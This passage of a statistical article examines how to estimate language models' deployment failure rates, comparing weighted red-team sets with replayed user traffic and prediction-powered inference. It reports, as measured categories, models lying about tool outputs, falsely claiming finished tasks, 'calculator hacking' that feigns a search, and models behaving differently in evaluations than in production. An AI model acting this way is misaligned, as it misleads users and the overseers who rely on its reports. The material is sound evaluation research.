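The figure of 1.92 is a large-sample approximation. Ouyang, Gong and Bondell (2026), in *Bayesian Inference of Contextual Bandit Policies via Empirical Likelihood*, found that in small samples such intervals contained the true value too often for one rule and too rarely for another. They treat the empirical likelihood as an ordinary likelihood, combine it with a prior and report the range of most probable values. In small samples, their intervals contained the true value at closer to the intended rate. As the samples grew, the two kinds of interval became nearly identical.

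The Bayesian version also gives probabilities for comparisons. On data imitating a trial of weight-loss treatments for adolescents, Ouyang and colleagues estimated a 92% probability that choosing each patient's treatment with a statistical model would raise the success rate by more than ten percentage points over random assignment. A developer might want a similar probability that a new model improves on its predecessor. The method would need adapting, because Ouyang and colleagues compare two sets of weights on the same outcomes, while testing two models on the same prompts gives two sets of outcomes with the same weights.

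### Survey practice with non-probability samples

Surveys of volunteers present nearly the same problem as hand-written red-team prompts, and statisticians now have standard software for them. *nonprobsvy* (Chrostowski, Chlebicki and Beręsewicz, 2025) describes a package that works with either individual records from a random sample or the whole population, or only population averages or totals, which is all an outside laboratory would have if it relied on a developer's published figures. The package can estimate selection probabilities and calibrate them at the same time, so that the inverse-propensity weights reproduce the known averages.

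Most of its methods rest on three assumptions, and red-teaming strains all of them. First, whether a unit enters the sample must not depend on its outcome, given the recorded features. Red-teamers who keep only the prompts that worked violate this assumption. Second, every unit in the population must have some chance of entering the sample, which is called the overlap condition. Third, units must enter independently of one another, but a tester who finds a successful attack tends to write many variations on it.

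Chrostowski and colleagues also warn of the big data paradox, in which a very large volunteer sample has little random error but is still biased, so its confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. They add that no single method suits all non-probability samples.

Chen and colleagues applied their version to All of Us, a US medical research programme that recruits volunteers and deliberately over-represents groups that earlier studies neglected. They estimated each participant's chance of joining by comparing the volunteers with a random national health survey, then raked the weights to census figures. They could check the weighted rates of common diseases against national benchmarks, whereas a developer seldom has such a benchmark for failures before release. They also cite a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, which concluded that weighting and calibration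 are important for such samples but cannot fully make up for the lack of random selection.

Empirical likelihood can also start from estimated selection probabilities. *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces $\sum_i\log p_i$ with $\sum_i\tilde d_i\log p_i$, where $\tilde d_i$ is here the normalised inverse of prompt $i$'s estimated selection probability. With no further constraints, the solution is $p_i=\tilde d_i$, which is normalised IPW. Adding known averages then moves the weights only as far as needed to match them. In large samples the point estimates are equivalent to those of existing methods, and the advantage is again in the intervals, which cannot extend below 0% or above 100%. In the paper's simulations, the benefit was greatest for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a prompt produces a failure.

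## The case for sampling deployment traffic directly

Weights can only change how much each tested prompt counts toward the estimate. If a red team never asks for help with a spreadsheet, no choice of weights will show how often the model fails on spreadsheet questions. Some researchers therefore prefer to skip the weights and test the model on prompts that users have sent.

A developer who draws $n$ prompts at random from deployment traffic can estimate θ as the share that fail, with a standard error of $\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/n}$. The developer needs no selection probabilities or density ratios, and doesn't have to assume that prompts with the same features fail equally often. In the running example, 1,000 random prompts give a standard error of 0.34 percentage points, about a third of the standard error from the weighted red-team set.

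A model has no deployment traffic to sample before its release, so the developer can only reuse prompts that users sent to the model's predecessor.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues call their version of this deployment simulation. They tested it on ChatGPT traffic and checked the forecasts against what happened after release. The procedure has six steps:

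1. Sample user messages uniformly from recent conversations with the old model.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete everything after it. What remains is the prefix.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies automatically for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
5. Grade each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
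6. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare.

The data came from about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine covered misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking did the grading.

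The method simulates only one reply per conversation, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

A random sample can also reveal failures that nobody was looking for. For example, GPT-5.1 would use its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search, a failure now called calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that their audit of simulated traffic would have caught this before release. A red team working from a list of known dangers would have had little reason to test for it.

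The prediction for GPT-5.4 was that no new misbehaviour would occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 turns. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 samples, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit of real traffic found nothing new. This result depends on the assumption that the audit catches any behaviour that appears at least ten times, and calculator hacking is the only real test of that so far.

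### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler ones. The first used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, with past releases as a guide to converting a failure rate on that set into a production rate. For each category they fitted

$$\log q=\alpha\log x+\beta,$$

where $x$ is a model's failure rate on Challenging Prompts and $q$ is its failure rate in production. They then put GPT-5.4's test result into the fitted line. This uses a red-team set without weighting any prompts, but each line has two parameters and only three earlier models to fit. The second baseline simply assumed that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 had.

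Deployment simulation's clearest success was in predicting the direction of change. Across three releases, harmful-content rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of Challenging Prompts' six misses were for extremism, where every model had zero failures on the test, so it predicted no change. Excluding extremism, deployment simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Across all 27 cases, including the small changes, deployment simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

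The forecast rates were also roughly the right size. Over 60 combinations of category and release, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a log scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. A high correlation is easier to achieve here than it looks, because some categories are a hundred times more common than others, and any forecast that preserved those differences would score well.

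The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 turns.

| Category | Deployment simulation | Challenging Prompts | GPT-5.2's rate | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | – | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
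| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | – | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | – | 11.0 | 35.2 |

Deployment simulation gave better forecasts than Challenging Prompts in 6 of the 9 categories that had both. The non-violent wrongdoing category illustrates the weakness of the fitted line. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the Challenging Prompts in that category, so the line predicted a failure rate near zero, but the model kept failing on ordinary traffic about as often as before.

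The 6-of-9 result is weaker evidence than its p-value of 0.047 suggests. Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts before anyone on the team looked at GPT-5.4's production results, and at first the forecasts were more accurate than the Challenging Prompts baseline in 8 of 9 categories. The team then found a mistake in the baseline estimates, and correcting it made the baseline stronger. Because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes, they don't treat the final result as confirmatory.

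Deployment simulation had no overall advantage over assuming that rates would not change. It scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues suggest that this was because GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories, and because their simulation had some constant bias that mattered most where little had changed. The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9.

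That split somewhat favors the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 wherever the rate changed that much. Nobody knows before release which categories those will be. The simulation is most useful as a warning. Lying about tools became three times as common with GPT-5.4, and the simulation forecast this almost exactly, while a developer who reused the old rate would have missed it.

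The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

The study also used the same automated graders before and after release. If a grader misses half of all harassment, it misses half in both the forecast and the real traffic, so the two still agree. OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier system cards, but the comparison tests whether the method can predict the failure rate the graders measure, which may differ from the rate careful human reviewers would find.

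### Errors from the prompts and errors from the simulation

A forecast can be wrong because users send the new model different prompts, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model works. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by also replaying GPT-5.4's own traffic through GPT-5.4. Let $r(5.4\to5.2)$ be the failure rate when GPT-5.4 answers prompts from GPT-5.2's traffic, and let $r(5.4)$ be its real rate in production. Then

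$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}}_{\text{change in prompts}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{simulated environment}}.$$

The first factor compares two sets of prompts in the same simulation, and the second compares simulation with reality on the same kind of traffic. The two errors can partly cancel if one factor is above 1 and the other is below 1.

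The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the production system, and they have since fixed that software.

Weights change only the mix of prompts, so at best they can correct the first factor.

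Tools are the harder part of the environment to reproduce. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times in one session, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from the date of the session, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When a third model was asked to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

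Replayed conversations also look less like tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as evaluations, and 5.4% of real ones. It isn't obvious which way a recognisable test biases the result. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions as agents in safety evaluations and in similar production situations, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted its results in opposite directions. A weighted red-team estimate could therefore be too high for reasons unrelated to the weights.

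### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent OpenAI traffic. The WildChat forecasts were also right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better in a category, compared with 50% for guessing.

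Sheahan and Carroll ran a similar test on five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat rates and production rates. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Predictions this accurate can distinguish common failures from rare ones, but they are too imprecise for many release decisions.

The errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents and tools. About two-thirds of the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which the graders used to detect misaligned behaviour. In Williams and colleagues' test, removing this reasoning raised the average error in those categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

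An outside laboratory could apply moment calibration to WildChat instead of a red-team set. WildChat contains plenty of ordinary chat, so matching a developer's published averages would require much less extreme weights. This approach would not help with long sessions that use tools, because WildChat contains almost none.

### Combining a sample with predictions

A developer can run a model on a million prompts fairly cheaply, but having experts check a million replies is expensive. Statisticians have developed methods that use cheap predictions for most of the data and correct them with a smaller set of reliable labels.

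The older method, doubly robust estimation, combines weights with an outcome model, which predicts from a prompt's features how likely the model is to fail. Let $\hat f(x)$ be that prediction and $\hat w(x)$ the estimated density ratio. With $N$ logged prompts and $n$ tested red-team prompts, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DR}}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat f(x_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat w(x_i)\{y_i-\hat f(x_i)\}.$$

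The first sum averages the predictions over deployment traffic. The second uses the red-team results to estimate how wrong the predictions are, and weights those errors to resemble deployment. Treat $\hat f$ and $\hat w$ as fixed, which analysts arrange by fitting them on separate data. The bias is then

$$\mathbb{E}_p[\hat f-f]+\mathbb{E}_q[\hat w(f-\hat f)]=\mathbb{E}_q\big[(w-\hat w)(\hat f-f)\big],$$

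because an average over deployment equals a $w$-weighted average over the red-team distribution. Shi, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift*, use this identity to evaluate models on populations for which they have no reliable labels.

The bias is the product of the errors in the outcome model and the density ratio, so the estimate is consistent if either one is right. If both are off by 10%, the bias is at most about 1% of θ. A developer who knows the selection probabilities already has the right weights and can use any outcome model, even a poor one.

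Earlier, doubling the ordinary prompts' weights in the running example raised the average estimate from 1.19% to 2.18%. Suppose the developer also has an outcome model that is correct for attacks but predicts a failure rate of 0.8% for ordinary prompts instead of 1%. With the same doubled weights, the doubly robust estimate would average 1.39%, and its error would be a fifth as large.

Doubly robust estimation still assumes covariate shift and overlap. If the test has no ordinary prompts, the estimate for them comes entirely from the outcome model, and there is no test data to check it against. The method also does little to improve precision here. An outcome model that gives every ordinary prompt the same 1% chance of failure can't predict which one will fail, so a single failure among the hundred ordinary prompts still moves the estimate by about a percentage point.

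Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the estimated weights by drawing the labelled sample at random from deployment. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that it has the same structure as doubly robust estimation. Let $\hat y_j$ be an automated judge's verdict on reply $j$, and let $y_i$ be an expert's verdict. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PP}}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat y_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat y_i).$$

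The method still works if the judge is badly biased, because the second sum estimates the judge's average error and removes it. But it requires the labelled replies to be a random sample of deployment traffic and the experts to label them correctly.

A good judge makes the estimate more precise. Suppose the judge in the running example catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of safe replies. It would flag about 1.57% of 100,000 replies as failures. Correcting this rate with 1,000 expert labels gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 0.25 percentage points, compared with 0.34 from the labels alone. But if the judge wrongly flagged 2% of safe replies, the standard error would be 0.46, worse than having no judge. A refinement called PPI++ prevents this in large samples by giving a poor judge less weight.

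The developer can do better by choosing which replies the experts check. Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, build on a method in which each reply has a known probability $\pi(x_j)$ of getting an expert label. With $D_j$ equal to 1 if an expert checks reply $j$ and 0 otherwise, the estimate with a single judge is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[\hat y_j+\frac{D_j}{\pi(x_j)}(y_j-\hat y_j)\Big].$$

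This is inverse-propensity weighting applied to the judge's mistakes instead of the model's failures. The variance is smallest when $\pi(x_j)$ is proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on replies like $j$. Brawand and colleagues extend the method to choose, for each item, which of several judges with different costs to consult. Their proof requires every probability to stay above a positive minimum.

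In the example, about 32% of the replies the judge flags are wrong, compared with about 0.12% of the rest, so a flagged reply should be 16 times as likely to get an expert check. Experts would then check about 204 of the 1,565 flagged replies and 796 of the others.

| How the developer uses 1,000 expert labels | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random sample, no judge | 0.34 |
| Random sample, correcting the judge | 0.25 |
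| More checks where the judge is often wrong | 0.14 |

The last figure can be unreliable because the 796 checks on unflagged replies would find only about one missed failure on average, and each failure found would raise the estimate by 0.12 points. If the checks found none, which has a 38% chance of happening, the estimate would be too low and its interval too narrow.

A judge's accuracy also varies with the kind of reply. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) divides replies into equal groups by the judge's confidence, estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates within each group, and averages the groups' failure rates, weighted by size.

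### Objections to relying on random samples

One objection from those who favour weighting is that outside laboratories have no deployment log to sample, and neither does a company launching its first product. Even OpenAI used only part of its traffic. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. Their rates describe only the remaining traffic, and people who opt out may well ask different things.

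Moment calibration only partly avoids this problem, since someone still has to calculate the averages from a log.

Traffic also changes over time. A new tool, a news event or the start of the school year can alter what people ask, and attackers look for new tricks once a model is public. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though updates to the model's instructions caused some of the weekly variation. They concluded that a developer should probably use the most recent traffic instead of a long history, but warned that their results don't cover a sudden expansion in what models can do.

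Weighting doesn't solve this problem, because it also requires a target distribution of prompts, and the only one available comes from past traffic. But it does let a developer easily calculate θ for a different distribution without testing more prompts. In the running example, θ would rise from 1.19% to 1.38% if attacks rose from 1% to 2% of traffic. A developer with a random sample can do the same calculation if the sample contains enough attacks to estimate their failure rate.

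The most serious objection to sampling deployment traffic directly is that a random sample will often miss rare failures. A random sample of 1,000 prompts from the example would include only about ten attacks. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) estimates how often models trained to write secure code produce insecure code, using 1,024 labelled outputs from a setting in which these lapses are more common. When the same number of labelled outputs came from direct sampling, they contained no failures for most of the behaviours tested.

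*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies the same reasoning to inputs. It uses a small number of trial runs to learn which inputs cause failures, samples those inputs more often, and corrects the result with importance weights. Among models that all scored above 99.9%, estimated failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4. Uniform sampling would need a very large sample to detect that difference.

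Williams and colleagues accept this point. They propose that future versions of deployment simulation sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for the bias. This is inverse-propensity weighting with probabilities the developer has chosen.

### Random samples for ordinary traffic, targeted samples for attacks

A developer can combine the approaches by splitting the log into ordinary and high-risk prompts and sampling each group separately. If $s$ is the high-risk share of the log, and $\hat f_O$ and $\hat f_H$ are the failure rates in the two samples, then

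$$\hat\theta=(1-s)\hat f_O+s\hat f_H,$$

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx(1-s)^2\frac{f_O(1-f_O)}{n_O}+s^2\frac{f_H(1-f_H)}{n_H}.$$

A classifier can do the splitting, and as with Pinterest's risk scores, its mistakes reduce precision without causing bias. OpenAI's alignment research blog, *Research and Releases*, describes a broadly similar tool called LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the most useful data for safety evaluation.

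Splitting the sample barely helps in the running example, where most failures come from ordinary prompts. Suppose instead that the developer has reduced the ordinary failure rate to 1 in 10,000, while attacks still succeed 20% of the time. θ is then 0.21%, and attacks cause 95% of the failures. A random sample of 1,000 prompts would contain about two failures and give a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. Testing 700 ordinary prompts and 300 attacks from the log would reduce this to 0.044 points, as precise as a random sample of about 11,000.

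Using the red team's own prompts for the high-risk group saves effort, but it gives an accurate estimate only if red-team attacks succeed as often as users' attacks. That is unlikely when testers are more skilled than most users. If users' attacks succeed only 5% of the time, the true θ in this example is 0.06%, but the estimate is still 0.21%. A developer might accept such an estimate as a cautious upper figure, but it could also be too low, since a few determined users may find attacks that the red team missed.

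Red-team results are safer to use in the prediction-powered formulas. A developer can train the outcome model, the judge or the risk classifier on them, then correct the predictions with labels on log entries sampled with known probabilities. Red-team prompts that resemble real attacks then make the estimate more precise, and a mismatch doesn't bias it.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation with the monitoring of models during training and use, and treats fixed test sets and adversarial auditing as separate methods.

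## Whether the selection probabilities of red-team prompts are known

IPW and ELW both use a selection probability π for every tested prompt. Whether a developer can supply these probabilities depends on how the prompts got into the red-team set. The table lists five ways this happens, from the best documented to the worst.

| How prompts entered the set | What the developer knows about π | Usable estimators of θ |
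|---|---|---|
| Random draws from a log | Exact values, if recorded | IPW, normalised IPW, ELW |
| Flags from a risk classifier | Exact values if the score sets a chance of selection; zero below a strict cutoff | The same three, but only if unflagged prompts also had a chance |
| Failures of an earlier model | An estimate, from rerunning the earlier model | The same three with estimated π, preferably combined with an outcome model |
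| Prompts written by people | Nothing, since no π exists | Normalised density-ratio weights, moment calibration, doubly robust estimation |
| Prompts generated adaptively | Nothing, and the source distribution keeps changing | None that is reliable |

Selection probabilities are easy to know when the developer draws prompts at random and saves each prompt's probability at the time of the draw. If the probabilities depend on a risk classifier that the developer later retrains, recomputing them from the new scores would give the wrong weights.

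A strict cutoff on which prompts are tested can make the ELW estimate badly wrong. If the developer in the running example drew 900 of the log's 10,000 attacks and nothing else, every tested prompt would have π = 0.09, so ELW would weight them equally and estimate θ at 20% instead of 1.19%. The developer could detect this error from the size of the log, because testing 9% of its million prompts would have produced 90,000 tests, not 900. Comparing $N\hat\alpha$ with $n$ is a quick check to run before using ELW weights.

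OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are prompts that earlier models handled badly. Williams and colleagues describe them as production data, "albeit adversarially selected." If a developer keeps every logged prompt on which the old model failed, then π(x) is $g(x)$, the old model's chance of failing on that prompt. Suppose a new model has the same failure probabilities as the old one, 1% on ordinary prompts and 20% on attacks. The log of a million prompts yields 9,900 ordinary prompts and 2,000 attacks. On a fresh try, the new model fails on about 99 of these ordinary prompts and 400 of these attacks, or 4.2% of the kept prompts. Weighting each failure by $1/g(x)$ gives 9,900 + 2,000 failures per million, or 1.19% again.

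In practice, $g(x)$ is hard to estimate. If the old model fails on a prompt 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 reruns produce no failures, which makes the estimated probability zero. A prompt that only the new model fails on can never enter the set, so the failure-rate estimate also misses any weakness the new model introduced. If people chose which failures to keep, that adds a selection step whose probability is not recorded.

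ELW can't be used with prompts that people wrote for the test, because they don't come from a log of known size. Pooling 1,000 written prompts with 1,000 deployment prompts and setting $N$ to 2,000 doesn't solve this, because ELW would then estimate the failure rate of the pool instead of θ. In the running example, the pool's rate is 9.6%, halfway between the red-team rate and θ.

Prompts from adaptive attacks are even harder to weight. An attacker model writes each prompt in response to the target's last reply, so the distribution of prompts depends on the model under test and changes during the attack. The attacker assigns a probability to every prompt it writes, so $q(x)$ may be computable, but nobody can compute the corresponding $p(x)$. Attacks also tend to stop when they succeed, so whether a prompt gets written depends on whether earlier ones failed.

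### Estimating the density ratio with a classifier

For written prompts, the usual substitute for π is a density ratio, which the analyst can estimate with a classifier that separates deployment prompts from red-team prompts. With 1,000 prompts from each source in the running example, the training data contain 990 ordinary prompts from deployment and 100 from the red team. A good classifier gives an ordinary prompt odds of 9.9 to 1 of having come from deployment, and 9.9 is the correct weight. The two samples can differ in size because, as *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) points out, the ratio is the same once the analyst corrects for the proportions.

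Estimating the ratio with a classifier works badly when the two samples are too easy to tell apart. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) explains why with two bell curves centred on $m$ and $-m$. The log of their true ratio is a straight line with slope $2m$. But if the samples drawn from them happen not to overlap, a steeper line always fits better, so the fitted slope grows towards infinity. In a red-team test, every tested prompt would then get a ratio close to zero. Rescaling the weights to sum to one would give nearly all the weight to the red-team prompt that looked most like deployment, and the estimate of θ would be close to 0% or 100%, depending on whether the model's reply to that prompt was a failure.

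Public red-team sets look very different from ordinary traffic. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of chatbot conversations. Benchmark prompts had an average word-based similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries, and a neural measure gave almost the same gap. Kaur concludes that finding no failures on such a benchmark implies nothing about deployment without a further assumption linking the benchmark to deployment. The comparison doesn't show how similar the benchmarks are to real attacks, which could be much closer to them than ordinary queries are.

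*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) found that classifiers usually estimate density ratios well when the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio, is below about 20. Above that, the error fell only linearly as the sample grew exponentially. At a divergence of 20, a typical prompt from one source is about 500 million times rarer in the other, so even perfect ratios would be useless for weighting a test of ordinary size.

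The paper's remedy is to construct a chain of intermediate distributions, train a classifier for each neighbouring pair, and multiply the resulting ratios. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) argues that each classifier is trained on its own pair but applied to samples from the two original distributions, where it can be badly wrong. Its method instead trains a single classifier on several distributions at once. Both methods may improve the ratios, but they don't add ordinary prompts to a red-team set.

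Another repair keeps the estimated quantity bounded. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, compare deployment with a mixture that contains a share $a$ of deployment and $1-a$ of the test distribution. This relative ratio is

$$\phi(x)=\frac{w(x)}{a\,w(x)+1-a},$$

which can't exceed $1/a$. They estimate φ, cap it, and convert it back to $w$. The method is consistent if the true ratios are not too heavy-tailed and φ is smooth enough. However, the conversion magnifies errors near the limit. With $a=1/2$, the ordinary prompts' weight of 9.9 corresponds to φ = 1.82. If the estimate were 1.90, less than 5% too high, the weight would come out as 19.

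Density ratios can work when the two sources are similar. *Fisher Random Walk* (2025), a study of how to compare language models, weighted clinical knowledge exam questions to resemble college medicine questions. It reduced each question's embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, to a few dimensions before estimating the ratios. The weighted results closely matched those from the college medicine questions, but the unweighted results didn't. But a jailbreak and a request for a recipe differ much more than two medical exams do. Reducing prompts to a few dimensions also discards details of wording, and Angell and colleagues found that rewording alone can change the chance of harm by orders of magnitude.

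An analyst can check for poor overlap by plotting histograms of the estimated log ratios for both samples, as *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) suggests. If the histograms are far apart, the samples barely overlap. Adding an outcome model doesn't solve this problem. In a simulation in *OTROPE* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models from existing data, nearly all the density ratios were close to zero under a strong shift, so the doubly robust correction almost vanished and left the outcome model's errors in place.

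### Precision when the developer estimates π

Prompts from a log do have selection probabilities, and a developer who didn't record them can fit a model, such as a logistic regression of selection on the prompts' features. Liu and Fan's Theorem 2 covers this case, assuming that the model has the right form. With a single fitted coefficient, each logged prompt contributes

$$\frac{Dy}{\pi}-\theta-b_y h-c\Big(\frac{D}{\pi}-1-b_1h\Big)$$

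to the large-sample error. Here $h$ is the prompt's contribution to the error in the fitted coefficient. The constants $b_y$ and $b_1$ are the averages of $y\pi'/\pi$ and $\pi'/\pi$, where $\pi'$ is the rate at which π changes with the coefficient. Each estimator has the same value of $c$ as before.

ELW's value of $c$ gives the smallest variance when π is known. The terms in $h$ change which value is best, but ELW still uses the original value, so either form of IPW may be more precise. Liu and Fan therefore state that ELW is no longer guaranteed to be more efficient than IPW.

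The advantage disappears if the developer divides the log into groups and estimates π in each group as the share of that group's prompts that entered the test. The inverse-propensity weights then sum to exactly one, and IPW, normalised IPW and ELW all give the same estimate. Developers are likely to estimate π this way for red-team prompts, since topic and risk band are often the only features available.

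Estimating π can even improve precision. If the developer fits a correct model of π by maximum likelihood, the variance formula for ELW gains a term that can only reduce the variance. But a model of the wrong form biases the estimate, and Theorem 2 doesn't cover that error.

### How well estimated probabilities have worked

Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, measured the damage from estimating selection probabilities when the correct ones are known. The task was to use records collected under one rule to predict how well another rule for allocating a limited budget would perform, such as one that offers a discount to the customers with the highest scores. Li ran the estimators on five datasets with the exact probabilities, then with estimates from three models. A floor of 0.02 on every probability kept all the weights at or below 50.

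IPW's bias exceeded 10% in 6.3% of the configurations when the probabilities were exact and in 37% to 63% when they were estimated. Using estimated probabilities also made the typical error 1.9 to 4.9 times as large. No other change that Li tested did as much harm. Doubly robust estimation was almost unaffected because the outcome model made up for the bad weights. Its relative error was 0.037 with exact probabilities and between 0.036 and 0.042 with estimated ones.

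The effective sample size (ESS) could also become unreliable as a warning of large errors when the probabilities were estimated. Li measured how well a low ESS identified the configurations with large errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score was 0.85 with exact probabilities, 0.84 with a flexible machine-learning model and 0.54 with logistic regression. It fell to 0.05 with a model that gave everyone the same probability, which means that a high ESS indicated a bad estimate. ESS remained useful with the flexible model, but that model made the IPW estimates worse than the other models did because it produced larger weights.

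The same thing would happen if the developer in the running example assumed that all 1,000 tested prompts had equal selection probabilities. The ESS would be 1,000 instead of 102, and the estimate would be the raw 18.1%. Li's figures are for a difficult case, since the rule that generated the records was hard to reconstruct, and the best model's estimates had a correlation of only 0.30 with the true probabilities. A simple selection rule would be easier to recover, but a red-teamer's judgement about which prompts are worth trying probably isn't simple.

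A study of language models shows that weights can leave most of the bias in place even when nothing looks wrong. Researchers sometimes test whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer by changing a step and checking whether the answer changes to match. Some include only problems the model originally got right. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, ran such a test with GLM-5.3 on 1,000 arithmetic problems and also scored the ones it had got wrong, so they knew the true rate. The answer changed to match on 50.7% of all the problems, but on 58.1% of the 515 that the model had answered correctly.

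This gap of 7.4 percentage points follows an exact formula. If $A$ is 1 when the model responds properly and $C$ is 1 when its original answer is correct, then

$$\text{gap}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A,C)}{\Pr(C=1)}.$$

The same algebra applies to a red-team set selected from a log. The gap between the set's failure rate and θ is the covariance between failure and selection, divided by α. Weighting removes only the part of that covariance that the recorded features explain.

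Pan and Pan estimated the chance of a correct answer from the number of operations in each problem and applied normalised IPW. Logistic regression removed 23% of the gap, and a separate estimate for each number of operations removed 34%. The weights looked excellent, with a maximum of 3.83 and an ESS of 472 out of 515, but problems with the same number of operations still differed in ways that affected both the original answer and the response to the change. Red-team prompts on the same topic are likely to differ in the same way, but the size of their remaining bias can't be inferred from the arithmetic result.

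Chat logs have the opposite problem, because rich features predict selection too well. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used conversations with 15 models to estimate whether users leave after a model refuses a request. The comparison is possible because the same request may be refused in one conversation and answered in another. Kireyev estimated each prompt's chance of refusal from a 1,024-number embedding and a moderation score, then used a doubly robust method.

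Many refusals were predictable. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, and nearly half of these prompts had an estimated refusal probability above 0.9, leaving few similar conversations without a refusal for comparison. Kireyev limited the probabilities to between 0.02 and 0.98, and checked the results by dropping prompts outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9. In the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, this trimming typically changed the estimate by about 1 percentage point and never by more than 3. Six other combinations failed the precision requirements, including two where trimming cut the estimated loss of users from 24.5 to 18.0 points (Llama-2-13b-chat) and from 25.1 to 12.6 points (Claude-1). A developer who estimates π from detailed prompt embeddings could also get extreme probabilities and estimates that are sensitive to trimming.

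### Selection on failure, and tests the model recognises

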